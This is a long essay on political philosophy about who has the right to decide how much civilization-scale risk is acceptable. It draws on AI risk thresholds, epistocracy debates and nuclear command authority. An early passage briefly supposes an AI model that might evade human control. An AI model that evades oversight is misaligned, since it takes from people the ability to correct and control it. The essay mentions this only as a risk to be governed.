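# Who Decides How Much Catastrophic Risk Is Acceptable: Experts, Voters, Those Exposed or Developers

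## Two questions in every decision about catastrophic risk

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a decision-maker considers permissible given the benefits, costs and alternatives. The idea comes mainly from the regulation of ordinary hazards, where aviation authorities, nuclear inspectors and food safety agencies work with some notion of how much danger the public should have to live with. A large academic field has developed around it since the 1970s.

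The problem is harder when an activity could harm everybody at once. Physicists have had to ask whether an experiment might destroy the Earth, biologists whether a modified organism might escape the laboratory and spread, and AI companies whether a model might help terrorists acquire a biological weapon or might evade human control. A civilization-scale risk is the chance of an event that would kill a large share of humanity, end civilization or cause human extinction. Whoever lets such an activity go ahead accepts some of this risk, whether or not they say so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that AI companies implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable each time they decide to develop or release a system. Who may make that decision, and by what right, is an old question in political philosophy that has become pressing.

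### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Every decision about catastrophic risk raises two questions. The first is how large the risk is. The answer is a risk estimate, a judgement of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The second is how much risk is too much, which depends on what people value: what they would give up for the benefits, whom they think it fair to endanger, and how cautious they want to be when the facts are unclear.

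In ordinary safety management, organizations take the questions in order. As Koessler and colleagues describe the standard process, an organization estimates the risk and compares it with a limit set beforehand. If the estimate is over the limit, the organization adds safety measures and starts again. This limit is called a risk threshold. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power publish theirs as numbers, whereas AI companies first adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards.

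Analysis alone cannot set the limit. Someone has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of making the activity safer should count, and judge whether, under uncertainty, it is worse to stop a safe project or allow an unsafe one. Koessler and colleagues add the value of a human life and the weight given to future generations, and they expect these questions to be harder for a society to settle than for any one person.

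Suppose two members of a review committee, Ines and Tom, accept a report's conclusion that a proposed experiment has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. Ines votes for the experiment because she expects the results to lead to medicines that will save 200,000 lives, and she thinks that justifies the risk. Tom accepts all her figures but votes against it. He thinks that no gain of that size justifies risking all of humanity, and that a committee of nine has no right to take that risk. Better measurements would not settle their disagreement, because it isn't about anything measurable. If two other members agreed on how much risk was acceptable but their estimates of the risk differed a thousandfold, a better calculation would settle the matter.

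In practice the two questions overlap. Scientists usually treat announcing an effect that does not exist as a worse error than missing a real one, and they set their standards of proof accordingly. Those standards suit a textbook but can be wrong for a safety decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Grounding a sound plane causes a delay, while flying a defective one may kill everyone on board, so it makes sense to act on evidence too weak for a journal. An expert who reports "no proven danger" has therefore already chosen which error to risk. A cruder problem is that once a limit exists, a company that wants to proceed has a reason to produce a low estimate, and it has plenty of room to do so where the estimate rests on judgement. Keeping the questions apart is still useful because it shows which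 part of a dispute evidence could settle, but whoever makes the estimate will have some influence over the decision.

### What expected deaths count and what they leave out

Risk analysts commonly put likelihood and severity together by multiplying them. The product of the probability of an accident and the number of people it would kill is the expected number of deaths. This use of the word "risk" entered risk analysis through a study of American nuclear reactors in 1975, and it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. For Ines and Tom's experiment, with a world population of some 8 billion, the sum is:

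1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths

Either no one dies or everyone does, and 8,000 is the average number of deaths over a long series of such gambles, which in reality would stop at the first loss. The figure is still useful because "one in a million" sounds like nothing until you translate it into 8,000 deaths. It also gives Ines a respectable argument, since 200,000 lives saved is 25 times as many.

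For each individual, meanwhile, the risk looks ordinary. Each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is the yearly limit many regulators set for the risk to any one member of the public. Neither this figure nor the expected total shows that the deaths would all happen at once.

Whether that fact should matter is disputed. Suppose the choice is between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who simply minimizes them must choose the gamble with fifty lives. Many people would choose the other gamble to avoid the larger disaster. Minimizing expected deaths also conflicts with the common idea that spreading a risk is fairer than concentrating it on one person. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death yields 0.9 expected deaths, and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance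 each yields 1.0, so the rule favors exposing the one person. A defender can answer that people who avoid large disasters in this way accept more deaths on average, twice as many in the first comparison. That reply is serious when the disaster kills fifty people, but weaker when it kills everyone, because the loss then includes things that a count of the living leaves out.

Future people are the most obvious of these. If another 800 billion people would otherwise have lived (a round number for illustration), counting them equally raises the expected loss from 8,000 to 808,000, and the benefit of Ines's medicines no longer outweighs it. Philosophers disagree about whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, so a decision-maker who uses either figure is taking a side.

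The sum also leaves out irreversibility. After an accident that kills fifty people, others can compensate the families, rebuild and change the rules, but after extinction nobody is left to do so. Koessler and colleagues think it prudent to leave a wider margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms, and by that standard extinction calls for the widest margin.

A total also doesn't show who gains. Most people tolerate the danger from other people's cars because they drive, or depend on people who do, and impose a similar danger in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk argues more generally that exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. An experiment that endangers 8 billion people for the profit of a few investors would have trouble meeting that condition,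 even with an excellent ratio of lives saved to lives at stake.

Risk also accumulates with repetition. If a hundred laboratories each take a one-in-a-million chance every year for fifty years, they take it 5,000 times, for a total risk of about 0.5%, or one in two hundred. An estimate means little unless its author states whether it covers one experiment or a whole industry, and one year or a century.

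### How civilization-scale risks differ from ordinary regulated ones

Official limits on risk developed around hazards that people could partly avoid. A traveller who distrusts aircraft can take the train. When American nuclear regulators set safety goals in 1983, they considered the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within fifty miles, so a person who moved far enough away was no longer counted. No one can move out of range of an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. Koessler and colleagues conclude that limits for AI may need to cover the whole world, because companies sell their services everywhere and the harm could occur anywhere.

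Ordinary regulation also improves by learning from failures. Before cars with airbags went into mass production around 1990, safety engineers tested the airbags in simulated crashes with dummies representing people of many sizes, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured many people, mostly slightly. Engineers then studied the real accidents and substantially reduced how often and how badly people were hurt. After a civilization-scale accident, no one would be able to do such a study. People can learn something from near misses and small accidents, and Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to collect data on them, but nobody can be sure that small failures resemble the large one.

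The danger also reaches people the decision-maker does not answer to. A decision in California about an AI model may endanger people in Lagos and Lima, who have no vote in California, and people who would be born in 2100, who cannot vote yet.

Finally, there is no track record behind the estimate. An engineer can take the failure rate of a familiar component from long, well-documented use. For a new type of component, the engineer has only an expert's guess, which may look the same on paper. Estimates of extinction are closer to that guess. Past incidents supply little data, and the events are rare and may take forms that nobody has thought of, so the numbers come from models and expert judgement, which are less reliable. Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion. If a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail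 is one in a billion only if they fail independently. A single fire, or the same mistake in maintenance, can disable them all.

Each of these features appears in some area of ordinary regulation. Nuclear waste outlasts the generation that made it, and new drugs go on sale with a short track record. Civilization-scale risks combine all of these features, so regulators can't justify an imperfect limit in the usual way, by saying they can tighten it after something goes wrong.

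### Expertise, power and the right to decide

Suppose a company has built an AI model with dangerous abilities. The company has expertise, because its engineers understand the model better than anyone else. It also has power, because it keeps the model on its own servers and could release it tonight. But neither its expertise nor its power establishes that it has a right to expose the rest of the world to the model.

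Political philosophers have long drawn the same line for states. A government may claim a right to rule, and people may go along with it, without the government having that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls this de facto authority, and calls it legitimate authority when the government does have the right. Some social scientists, following Max Weber, use "legitimacy" for the public's belief that a ruler has the right. Here it means a person or body's moral right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. Including "endanger" extends the usual sense a little, because most of the philosophical literature concerns governments that issue commands. A laboratory commands nobody, but its decisions can determine whether strangers live, which seems reason enough to require that it have the same right.

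Technocracy, decision-making by technical experts inside or outside the state, treats expertise as a basis for authority. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what to do, but denies that this gives them authority. A doctor knows more than the patient, yet the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Someone who claims to rule because of what they know still has to answer "what makes you boss?", which is difficult partly because others may reasonably doubt who knows better. In a 2006 reply to Estlund, *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* in Cato Unbound, the economist Bryan Caplan called "because I know best" a far better answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point when a wrong decision would kill people who could have lived. But his reply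 doesn't settle how outsiders would recognize who knows best, which is hard when there is no track record.

The disagreement between them reflects two kinds of ground on which a body can claim legitimacy. On instrumental grounds, a body should decide because its decisions have good results. Joseph Raz argues that one party has authority over another if the second would do better, by its own reasons, to follow the first party's directives than to rely on its own judgement. A safety inspectorate would have authority over a laboratory if obeying it made the laboratory better at avoiding deaths that it already had every reason to avoid. Koessler and colleagues appeal partly to results when they prefer that regulators rather than companies set risk thresholds, since regulators have better incentives where a firm's activities harm outsiders. Instrumental arguments can count against elected governments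 as well as for them. Plato, for example, thought most people incapable of judging difficult political matters and wanted philosophers to rule.

Procedural grounds concern how a body treats people when it decides. In Peter Singer's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* presents it, people who must share a society but each insist on arranging it their own way are in effect each claiming to be dictator. Giving everyone an equal say is a fair compromise among those claims, and it remains fair even when the majority chooses badly.

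Estlund objects to relying on fairness alone. Flipping a coin is perfectly fair and much cheaper than an election, yet no one would accept laws made that way, so people must expect a vote to do better than chance. His own view relies on both fairness and accuracy, with the jury trial as its model. A verdict binds the jailer, within limits, even when it is mistaken, because trials tend to reach the right result and people can reasonably accept the procedure.

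Both grounds are harder to meet when the risk is civilization-scale. A body that claims to decide well about extinction cannot point to past cases in which it did. Most of the people at risk live outside its jurisdiction or have not been born, so it is also hard for the body to claim that it treats them as equals. An occasional wrong verdict is tolerable from Estlund's jury because the society that relies on the jury survives the mistake, but a society might not survive a wrong decision about a risk of this scale.

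Four parties claim the right to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Experts claim it because they understand the hazard and a mistake could be irreversible. Democratic institutions, meaning elected legislatures and the agencies and courts that apply their laws, claim it because setting the limit is a value judgement, on which no citizen outranks another. The people exposed claim it because their own lives are at stake, whether or not they have a vote in the country where the decision is made. Developers claim it because they build the technology, have inside knowledge of it and can act sooner than any government.

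## The case for letting experts decide

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a political system that gives more formal power to people who know more. Most arguments for expert rule start from experts' knowledge, but his starts from many voters' ignorance and a right he thinks everyone has not to be subject to their power. Epistocracy is milder than what the political scientist Robert Dahl called guardianship, rule by a qualified minority on behalf of everyone. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) proposes only that citizens should pass an exam before they vote. But the principle behind the exam applies to anyone who forces a grave decision on other people, and few decisions are graver than allowing an activity that might kill everybody.

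### The competence principle

Brennan imagines three juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway, the second pays attention to the evidence but convicts because of a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. The jurors later admit how they decided. Brennan holds that the defendant has no duty to accept any of these verdicts and the state has no right to enforce them, even if the defendant is guilty.

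He generalizes this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to significantly alter their life prospects, as a result of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way, even by a competent and reasonable one. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he also condemned decisions made in bad faith.

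If jurors decide your case carelessly, you can refuse their verdict even if they decide every other case carefully. A lucky result doesn't excuse carelessness either. Brennan imagines having bronchitis and seeing a physician who chooses a drug by consulting a witchdoctor, who reads its name in alphabet soup. Even if the drug turns out to be the right one, the physician has wronged him by exposing him to a serious risk of harm. Brennan bases the principle on people's right not to bear undue risk from careless decisions that they cannot escape.

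1. Governments impose their decisions by force, and the stakes are often very high. Bad monetary policy can turn a recession into a depression, and misrepresented intelligence can start a war.
2. The competence principle therefore covers governments as well as juries.
3. In a democracy voters choose the people who govern, so the principle covers electorates too.
4. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
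5. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust to the people who have to live with the results.

Brennan supports the fourth step with research finding that voters punish incumbents for bad weather, and with Bryan Caplan's evidence that voters hold systematically mistaken beliefs about economics. He attributes these errors to voters having little to gain from informing themselves, since a single vote almost never changes a result.

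The exam would do little about catastrophic risk. Brennan's test would cover basic social science and knowledge of the candidates, and a voter could pass it without being able to judge whether a modified virus would spread. The principle itself is more relevant, because it would disqualify a legislature that approved a dangerous experiment without understanding it. It might also disqualify a scientific panel, because nobody has a track record in estimating the chance of extinction. Brennan says that the principle leaves open whether we should have bosses at all, so where nobody is competent it might seem to forbid the experiment. But a ban is also a high-stakes decision that a government imposes by force, and Ines, the committee member who expected the experiment to save 200,000 lives, could demand that whoever imposes it be competent too.

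### Estlund's objections and Brennan's answers

David Estlund challenges arguments for letting experts decide by asking would-be rulers, "what makes you boss?" According to Brennan, Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) breaks the usual case for epistocracy into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. Estlund accepts the first two claims but calls the third the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a nutritionist may know exactly which diet would do you good and still have no right to force it on you.

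Brennan replies that he never makes the claim about authority. He argues only that ignorance and unreasonableness disqualify people from power, which he calls the "anti-authority tenet". This works well for a voting exam, because those who pass keep the one vote they already had. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because if a legislature loses the right to decide how much risk is acceptable, someone else has to decide. If a panel of virologists takes over, its members gain a power they did not have before, and disqualifying the legislature does not by itself justify giving them that power.

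Estlund's other objection is harder to avoid. His qualified acceptability requirement holds that any basis for distributing political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which means roughly every reasonable one. Reasonable people agree that some voters are incompetent, but they disagree about where to draw the line. Brennan himself illustrates the difficulty with Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of a clever and reasonable sister, so she may vote well and still fail the exam. Another voter may reasonably think economics is irrelevant when one of the candidates threatens civil liberties. Estlund also raises what he calls the demographic objection, that the people who pass might share hidden biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good.

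Brennan accepts the requirement and grants, for the sake of argument, that his exam would violate it, but he argues that restricted suffrage would still be less unjust than universal suffrage. Voting ages also draw a line that some reasonable people reject, since some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than some adults. He considers that a small injustice and thinks an exam would be about as unjust. Universal suffrage seems to him about as unjust as a policy of enforcing verdicts even when we have conclusive grounds for thinking the jurors incompetent.

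Both comparisons are open to doubt. Nearly everyone below the voting age will eventually pass it, so over a lifetime the age limit treats people much alike. Brennan says that almost anyone could pass the exam with enough effort, but he concedes that it might exclude members of historically oppressed groups more often than others. He blames the earlier oppression for that, and argues that requiring surgeons to have medical degrees isn't unjust merely because past injustice kept some groups out of medical school. But patients consent to their surgeon, and people who failed the exam would have no such choice about the voters who passed it. The jury comparison is also weak because the jurors in Brennan's examples confess, and we rarely have such good proof about an election.

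Disagreement over who is competent gets worse when the subject is extinction. Estlund concedes that giving the right issues to the right experts would improve decisions, but he doubts that anyone can know, and justify to the public, who those experts are. If a government fills a panel on how dangerous an AI model is allowed to be with researchers who take the risk of extinction seriously, people who think the risk is imaginary will call the panel rigged. If it appoints skeptics instead, people who worry about extinction will make the same complaint. Forecasting records on ordinary questions are only indirect evidence of which group judges the risk better.

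### How much risk an ignorant vote imposes

Since Brennan's principle rests on undue risk, it matters how much risk an ignorant vote creates. Umbers (2017), in *The Institutions of Democracy*, distinguishes two readings of Brennan's objection. On the individual reading, each incompetent voter wrongs other citizens. On the collective reading, the electorate as a body wrongs them. For an individual voter Umbers measures the risk in roughly this way:

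risk to one person = chance that the vote is decisive × chance that it goes to the worse option × harm that the worse option does to that person

With 200,001 voters who each have on average a 51% probability of choosing one side, the chance of casting the decisive vote is about 1 in 12.3 million. If the worse option would cost someone $10,000, a vote for it imposes an expected loss of a fraction of a cent on that person. Umbers concludes that nobody has a right against risks this small, since almost everything we do imposes some risk on others. In Lai's (2019) restatement of the argument in *Response to Umbers*, even a malicious vote is less dangerous than driving. Lai adds that this defense of incompetent voting creates a problem for democrats who believe in a duty to vote, because if incompetent votes are permissible when they make so little difference, democrats cannot condemn abstention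 for its effect on the outcome.

The calculation changes when the possible harm is extinction. Umbers cites an estimate that an average voter in the 2008 US presidential election had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. If one candidate's policies would raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a vote for that candidate would add 1 in 6 billion to each person's chance of dying. No individual would care about that, but over 8 billion people it comes to about 1.3 expected deaths.

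Umbers rejects adding up risks in this way. He argues that if a man walking his dog in a park poses a trivial risk to the only other visitor, the arrival of 10,000 more people does not make the walk unjust. This is plausible for dog walking, but a laboratory could use the same argument. If a one-in-a-billion risk of death is too small to violate anyone's rights, then an experiment that imposes it on 8 billion people violates nobody's rights, even though it would be expected to kill eight of them. Anyone who wants to hold laboratories responsible for small risks to everybody should hesitate to defend voters this way.

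The collective reading avoids this arithmetic, because an electorate always decides its own election. It is also the reading that matters for catastrophic risk, where the worry is that a whole country will choose leaders who ignore the danger. In a later article, *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Objection*, Umbers argues that both readings fail. *Voter incompetence and the legitimacy of representative democracy* concedes more to Brennan, accepting that legitimacy requires competence and that voters lack it. It still rejects his conclusion, distinguishing the competence of elections from that of the whole policymaking process. After an election, ministers, civil servants, scientific advisers and courts all have a part in decisions about a dangerous pathogen, and they may decide competently even if the voters could not.

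In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) objects that Brennan mistakes competence for trustworthiness. A virologist whose career depends on an experiment may understand its dangers well and still play them down. Brennan can answer that his later wording also requires good faith, but no exam can test for that. Moraro also doubts that epistocracy would reduce people's exposure to undue risk, and he thinks Brennan's reasoning leads to paternalism.

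### Porter and Gibbons on survival and the vote

Brennan's argument would apply to any serious political decision, whereas Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, base theirs on human survival. They work within the theory of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know what place they would have in society. Rawls argued that people in this imagined situation, which he called the original position, would guarantee everyone equal basic liberties. These include equal political liberty, which means one vote each and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons argue that people in the original position have reason to drop the guarantee of equal political liberty.

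Their argument begins with the claim that the parties would care a great deal about survival. The parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they must choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed, and no one would want their ancestors to have followed principles that made extinction more likely. Even parties who cared only about their own generation would worry, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, and a tenth of that would still be alarming. This step is hard to fault, since Rawls himself put basic needs ahead of the liberties because people must meet those needs before they can use their liberties.

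Porter and Gibbons also doubt that democracy always minimizes the risk. Voters are often ignorant and irrational, and politicians who want re-election prefer policies that bring visible benefits now and leave the burdens to people who cannot yet vote. Most existential risks are distant, improbable and technically complex, so democracies can easily neglect them. Porter and Gibbons acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because nobody could compare how political systems handled an extinction after it happened. Some of the evidence also applies to other political systems. They think most democracies would have been terribly underprepared for a much deadlier COVID-19, but so would most non-democracies.

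Porter and Gibbons use an analogy to turn this doubt into a reason for change. A man named Forrest has a few minutes to bet on a series of horse races. He knows little about the horses, but he has just seen one colt, which represents democracy, hobble past with three legs in casts. The colt might still be the fittest horse there, but Forrest has reason to doubt that it will win every race. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties should prefer "political experimentalism", which permits societies to try some non-democratic systems as long as those systems respect the other liberties. The candidates include epistocracies and "lottocratic" systems, which fill offices by lot.

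Forrest, however, could know more than the story allows. The alternatives include existing non-democracies, and Porter and Gibbons do not deny that democracies outperform them. They answer that liberal institutions, rather than elections, may explain the difference, and that democracy should be compared with non-democracies that keep the other liberties. That is a fair answer, but such systems have almost no record. Porter and Gibbons name no alternative that is known to do better, and they say that democracy itself might turn out best. They also ask whether democracy *always* minimizes existential risk, a very demanding test that perhaps no system could pass. Doubt about democracy is a reason to change only if some rival has better prospects, and so far we know only that one might.

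Porter and Gibbons could reply that dropping the guarantee merely keeps options open, but it would also weaken one protection against permanent, worldwide oppression, which they count as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. Their proposal would allow only inequalities that benefit everyone, including the people who lose political power, but someone would have to enforce that condition. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that governments have to take account of the interests of everyone who can vote, or risk losing power. People without a vote would lose that influence over the officials they relied on to enforce the condition, in exchange for a reduction in risk that nobody could promise them.

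Porter and Gibbons claim to give a significant but not decisive reason against the guarantee, and they set aside Rawls's argument that equal political liberty supports people's self-respect. They fear that reforms within democracy, such as an ombudsman for future generations or quotas for young legislators, would produce "ignorant and irrational long-termism". They expect more from legislative chambers of randomly selected citizens who hear expert advice, but object that these would have mainly advisory powers. A democracy could give these chambers stronger powers. Porter and Gibbons also compare their proposal with judicial review, which gives a few judges special power over the constitution without implying that other citizens are inferior. The comparison suggests a smaller change, in which everyone keeps an equal vote and the legislature hands one class of decisions to specialists.

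### Delegating to insulated agencies

Delegation of this kind is ordinary. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, start from the idea that, other things equal, delegating important and complex policy decisions to particularly competent citizens is desirable, and they treat representative democracy as an acceptable way to do it. Brennan uses "epistocracy" only for systems whose laws allocate power by competence, but their practical idea is close to his and doesn't require a competence exam.

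Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, made an influential American case for delegation to experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples was a lawsuit over a toxic waste site in New Hampshire. Most of the cleanup was complete, and the dispute was over a last stage that would cost $9.3 million. It would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer thought the same money could save many more lives elsewhere. He blamed such spending on a circle in which public alarm, rigid laws from Congress and uncertain science reinforce one another.

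His remedy was a small corps of career civil servants with experience in several parts of government. They would compare hazards across agencies and direct effort to where it would do the most good. They would have enough prestige and protection from politics to resist pressure during a public scare. Estlund's question is easy to answer here, because the legislature gave the corps its authority and can overrule or abolish it.

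Breyer's reasoning is strongest where people share an aim and dispute the means. Hardly anyone wants to spend millions protecting children who don't exist while real ones die of something cheaper to prevent. Ines and Tom, however, disagree about the aim. An agency that ranks hazards by expected deaths per dollar has already sided with Ines, and if Tom loses the argument inside an insulated agency, he has no obvious way to appeal. The public may also make the opposite error about catastrophic risks. Breyer worried that people fear small risks too much, whereas Porter and Gibbons complain that voters neglect enormous ones. Insulating the agency from public opinion could help with both problems, but it would not settle how large a chance of extinction to permit. A legislature could write that limit into law and leave the agency to estimate risks and enforce the limit. The experts would then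 have great influence, but they would no longer decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Capture, bias and obedience

Brennan himself warns that a party in power could use a voter exam to disenfranchise its opponents, and that interest groups might fight to capture the agency that runs it. He therefore suggests a trial in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire. Interest groups would have similar reason to seek control of an agency that could stop a profitable technology. That agency would also have to recruit from the small pool of people who understand the technology, many of whom have worked for the companies or hope to. Elected officials can be captured too, as Porter and Gibbons point out, but voters can remove them. Insulating an agency from politics is meant to produce steadier judgement, but it weakens that remedy.

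Experts have biases of their own. Gunn (2019), in an article also titled *Against Epistocracy*, notes a strong link between political knowledge and ideological dogmatism, and argues that Brennan gives no good reason to expect experts to avoid errors as damaging as those of voters. This objection is stronger against social scientists, the experts Brennan mainly relies on, than against engineers who can test a valve. But estimates of extinction risk rest largely on untested models and judgement, so the experts who make them are closer to the social scientists than to the engineers.

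Even a well-run system needs people to go along with it. *Stability in Liberal Epistocracies* uses Brennan's own evidence against him on this point. Brennan describes most voters as stubborn, partisan and apt to "double down" when shown they are wrong, and such people seem unlikely to accept the loss of their vote quietly. The paper considers the answer that good results would win them over, but argues that citizens who disagree deeply about what counts as a good policy will not agree that the results are good.

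That answer is weaker still for catastrophic risk, because the public can't see when an agency has prevented a disaster. If the agency forbids an experiment that would have killed everyone, people see only a cancelled experiment and the medicines it might have produced. A limit on extinction risk has to last for decades, and with only such losses to show year after year, the agency will probably face a politician who promises to abolish it. If the law allows that, the experts decide only for as long as voters let them. If it doesn't, nobody can take back the agency's power, and it can no longer claim that its authority comes from the legislature.

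## The case for democratic control

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985), Robert Dahl defended democracy partly because of the risk that nobody could take back power given to experts. He chose nuclear weapons because they seemed to make the best case for guardianship, or rule by experts, since few public issues are as complex and none could harm so many people.

### Why Dahl rejected guardians

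In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture version of the book's argument, Dahl says guardians would have to know how the world works and what each policy would lead to, which he calls instrumental knowledge. They would also need moral knowledge of which ends are worth pursuing, and enough virtue to pursue the public good instead of their own.

Dahl's main objection to rule by technical experts is that people can have technical knowledge without having good moral judgement. The American Catholic bishops said in a 1983 letter that starting a nuclear war could never be right, even on a limited scale. They found it harder to say whether a country may risk one. Deterrence involves that risk, because each side has to convince the other that it would fight a war that nobody could justify. Some opponents concluded that the United States should disarm alone if necessary. Defenders of deterrence answered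 that disarming would also risk war and would probably end in Soviet domination. A weapons scientist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but that estimate doesn't settle which of these dangers a government should accept. Dahl saw no reason to think that the officials who made nuclear policy had better moral judgement than other people, and he suspected that their specialism might even weaken it.

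He then asks us to choose between two strategies. The first offers a good chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills nearly everyone in the United States. The second makes war much more likely but would kill only about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities, so suppose that the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second, in a country of 240 million people:

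First strategy: 10% × 240 million = 24 million expected deaths

Second strategy: 40% × 60 million = 24 million expected deaths

Ines, who counts expected lives, would be indifferent. Tom, who refuses to risk losing everyone, would choose the second. Dahl says expertise cannot settle such a choice, and in real cases the probabilities are also guesses.

Experts are not especially consistent about risk. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people choose between two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain 200, but when the experimenters describe the same options in different words, most people choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as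 often as naive ones.

Dahl argues that no existing science combines the two kinds of knowledge that proper guardians would need. He proposes that anyone who claims otherwise should explain what they would do in a dozen fields of policy and have specialists in each field examine the answers. He also thinks that experts depend on assumptions that no science has confirmed. When the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, critics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. Arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later suggested that both sides go back to single warheads. The example shows that experts make serious mistakes, though it doesn't show that voters would have made fewer.

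Even wise guardians would be hard to choose and harder to remove. People who delegate authority can take it back, but under guardianship, Dahl says, their only remedy is revolution. He notes that many authoritarian governments of the twentieth century claimed to be the true guardians of the common good. Subordinates told their rulers what they wanted to hear, and no regime found a satisfactory way to select its guardians, train them or dismiss the bad ones. Dahl prefers democracy because he considers its failures less terrible, calling an imperfect democracy a misfortune for its people and an imperfect authoritarian regime an abomination.

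He adds that a people who govern themselves can learn from their mistakes. This is a good argument about taxes or schools, but not about a mistake that kills everyone. For civilization-scale risks, the case against guardians has to rest on the value judgements that experts cannot make for others and on the difficulty of removing bad rulers.

### Whether the people must be the ones to check

In *The Democracy and Substantive Justice* (2024), the philosopher Nikolai Shaveko criticizes the arguments that Dahl restated in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). If there are moral truths, he says, some people probably know them better than others, as in any other field, and philosophers who study moral questions will usually give more considered answers than people who don't. If there are none, he says, it still doesn't follow that the majority should decide. Shaveko thinks philosophers could help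 citizens work out what their own principles imply, but he does not conclude that philosophers may impose their views on others.

He also accepts that unchecked rulers go bad, but denies that the people must do the checking. Parts of an elite could check one another, as separate branches of government do now. Voters also do not decide who is competent in most professions. Physicists judge other physicists, and doctors get their licences without a public vote.

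The comparison with doctors works for risk estimates, because virologists can judge whether another virologist understands how a pathogen spreads. But no exam can test someone's judgment of how large a chance of extinction to accept, so a professional body could certify only that a person agrees with its members. Having elites check one another is a better suggestion, since it guards against a single corrupt agency, but it gives less protection when all the branches share an interest, as they might if the same industry supplied their experts.

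Shaveko's most troubling example for democrats comes from the legal philosopher Carlos Nino. All the residents of an apartment building except the man on the ground floor vote that he should pay to repair the lift. The near-unanimous vote doesn't make this fair. A country that votes to run a dangerous experiment for its own benefit treats foreigners in much the same way, but unlike the man on the ground floor, they have no vote.

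### How nuclear weapons escaped the voters

In a 1953 essay, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), Dahl wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". He allowed that this might be a passing adjustment by a healthy democracy. He was more pessimistic in his 1985 book. Americans, he wrote, had "turned over to a small group of people decisions of incalculable importance", and he doubted whether they could recapture "a control that in fact we have never had". Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, which quotes these lines, admires the book but dismisses its ideas for citizen participation as "so much tweaking". It argues that society should eliminate the weapons instead of adjusting to them.

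The literary scholar Elaine Scarry says that "we have to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy" (*Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, Harvard Magazine, 2014). Sterre van Buuren gives a more nuanced answer in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (Perspectives on Politics, 2025). She distinguishes the limits on democracy that follow from the weapons themselves from those that follow from governments' beliefs about strategy. She defines democracy as citizens' ability to control decisions through elections, through organizations such as parties and unions, or by taking part directly. Any of these requires political freedom, equality and enough information.

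The most visible limit on democratic control is that the decision to use nuclear weapons usually rests with one person. In every nuclear-armed state for which information is available, that decision belongs to the executive. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* notes that every American president since 1945 has had the sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Legislatures approve the budgets for the weapons, but van Buuren points out that funding an arsenal does not mean agreeing to its use.

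The usual justification is speed. Missiles may arrive within minutes of their detection, and an attack on the capital could kill everyone with authority to respond. Governments could let military officers decide in that case, but then the decision would fall to people nobody elected. Governments that want an elected leader to decide therefore adopt a procedure that leaves no time for anyone else to take part.

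Van Buuren shows that the need for a fast decision justifies little, because it applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, which is long enough to consult a group of legislators or judges. Even retaliation can wait if a country's submarines would survive the attack, and India has chosen to delay its own. But a delayed response is less certain, and governments that fear annihilation tend to seek as much certainty as they can get.

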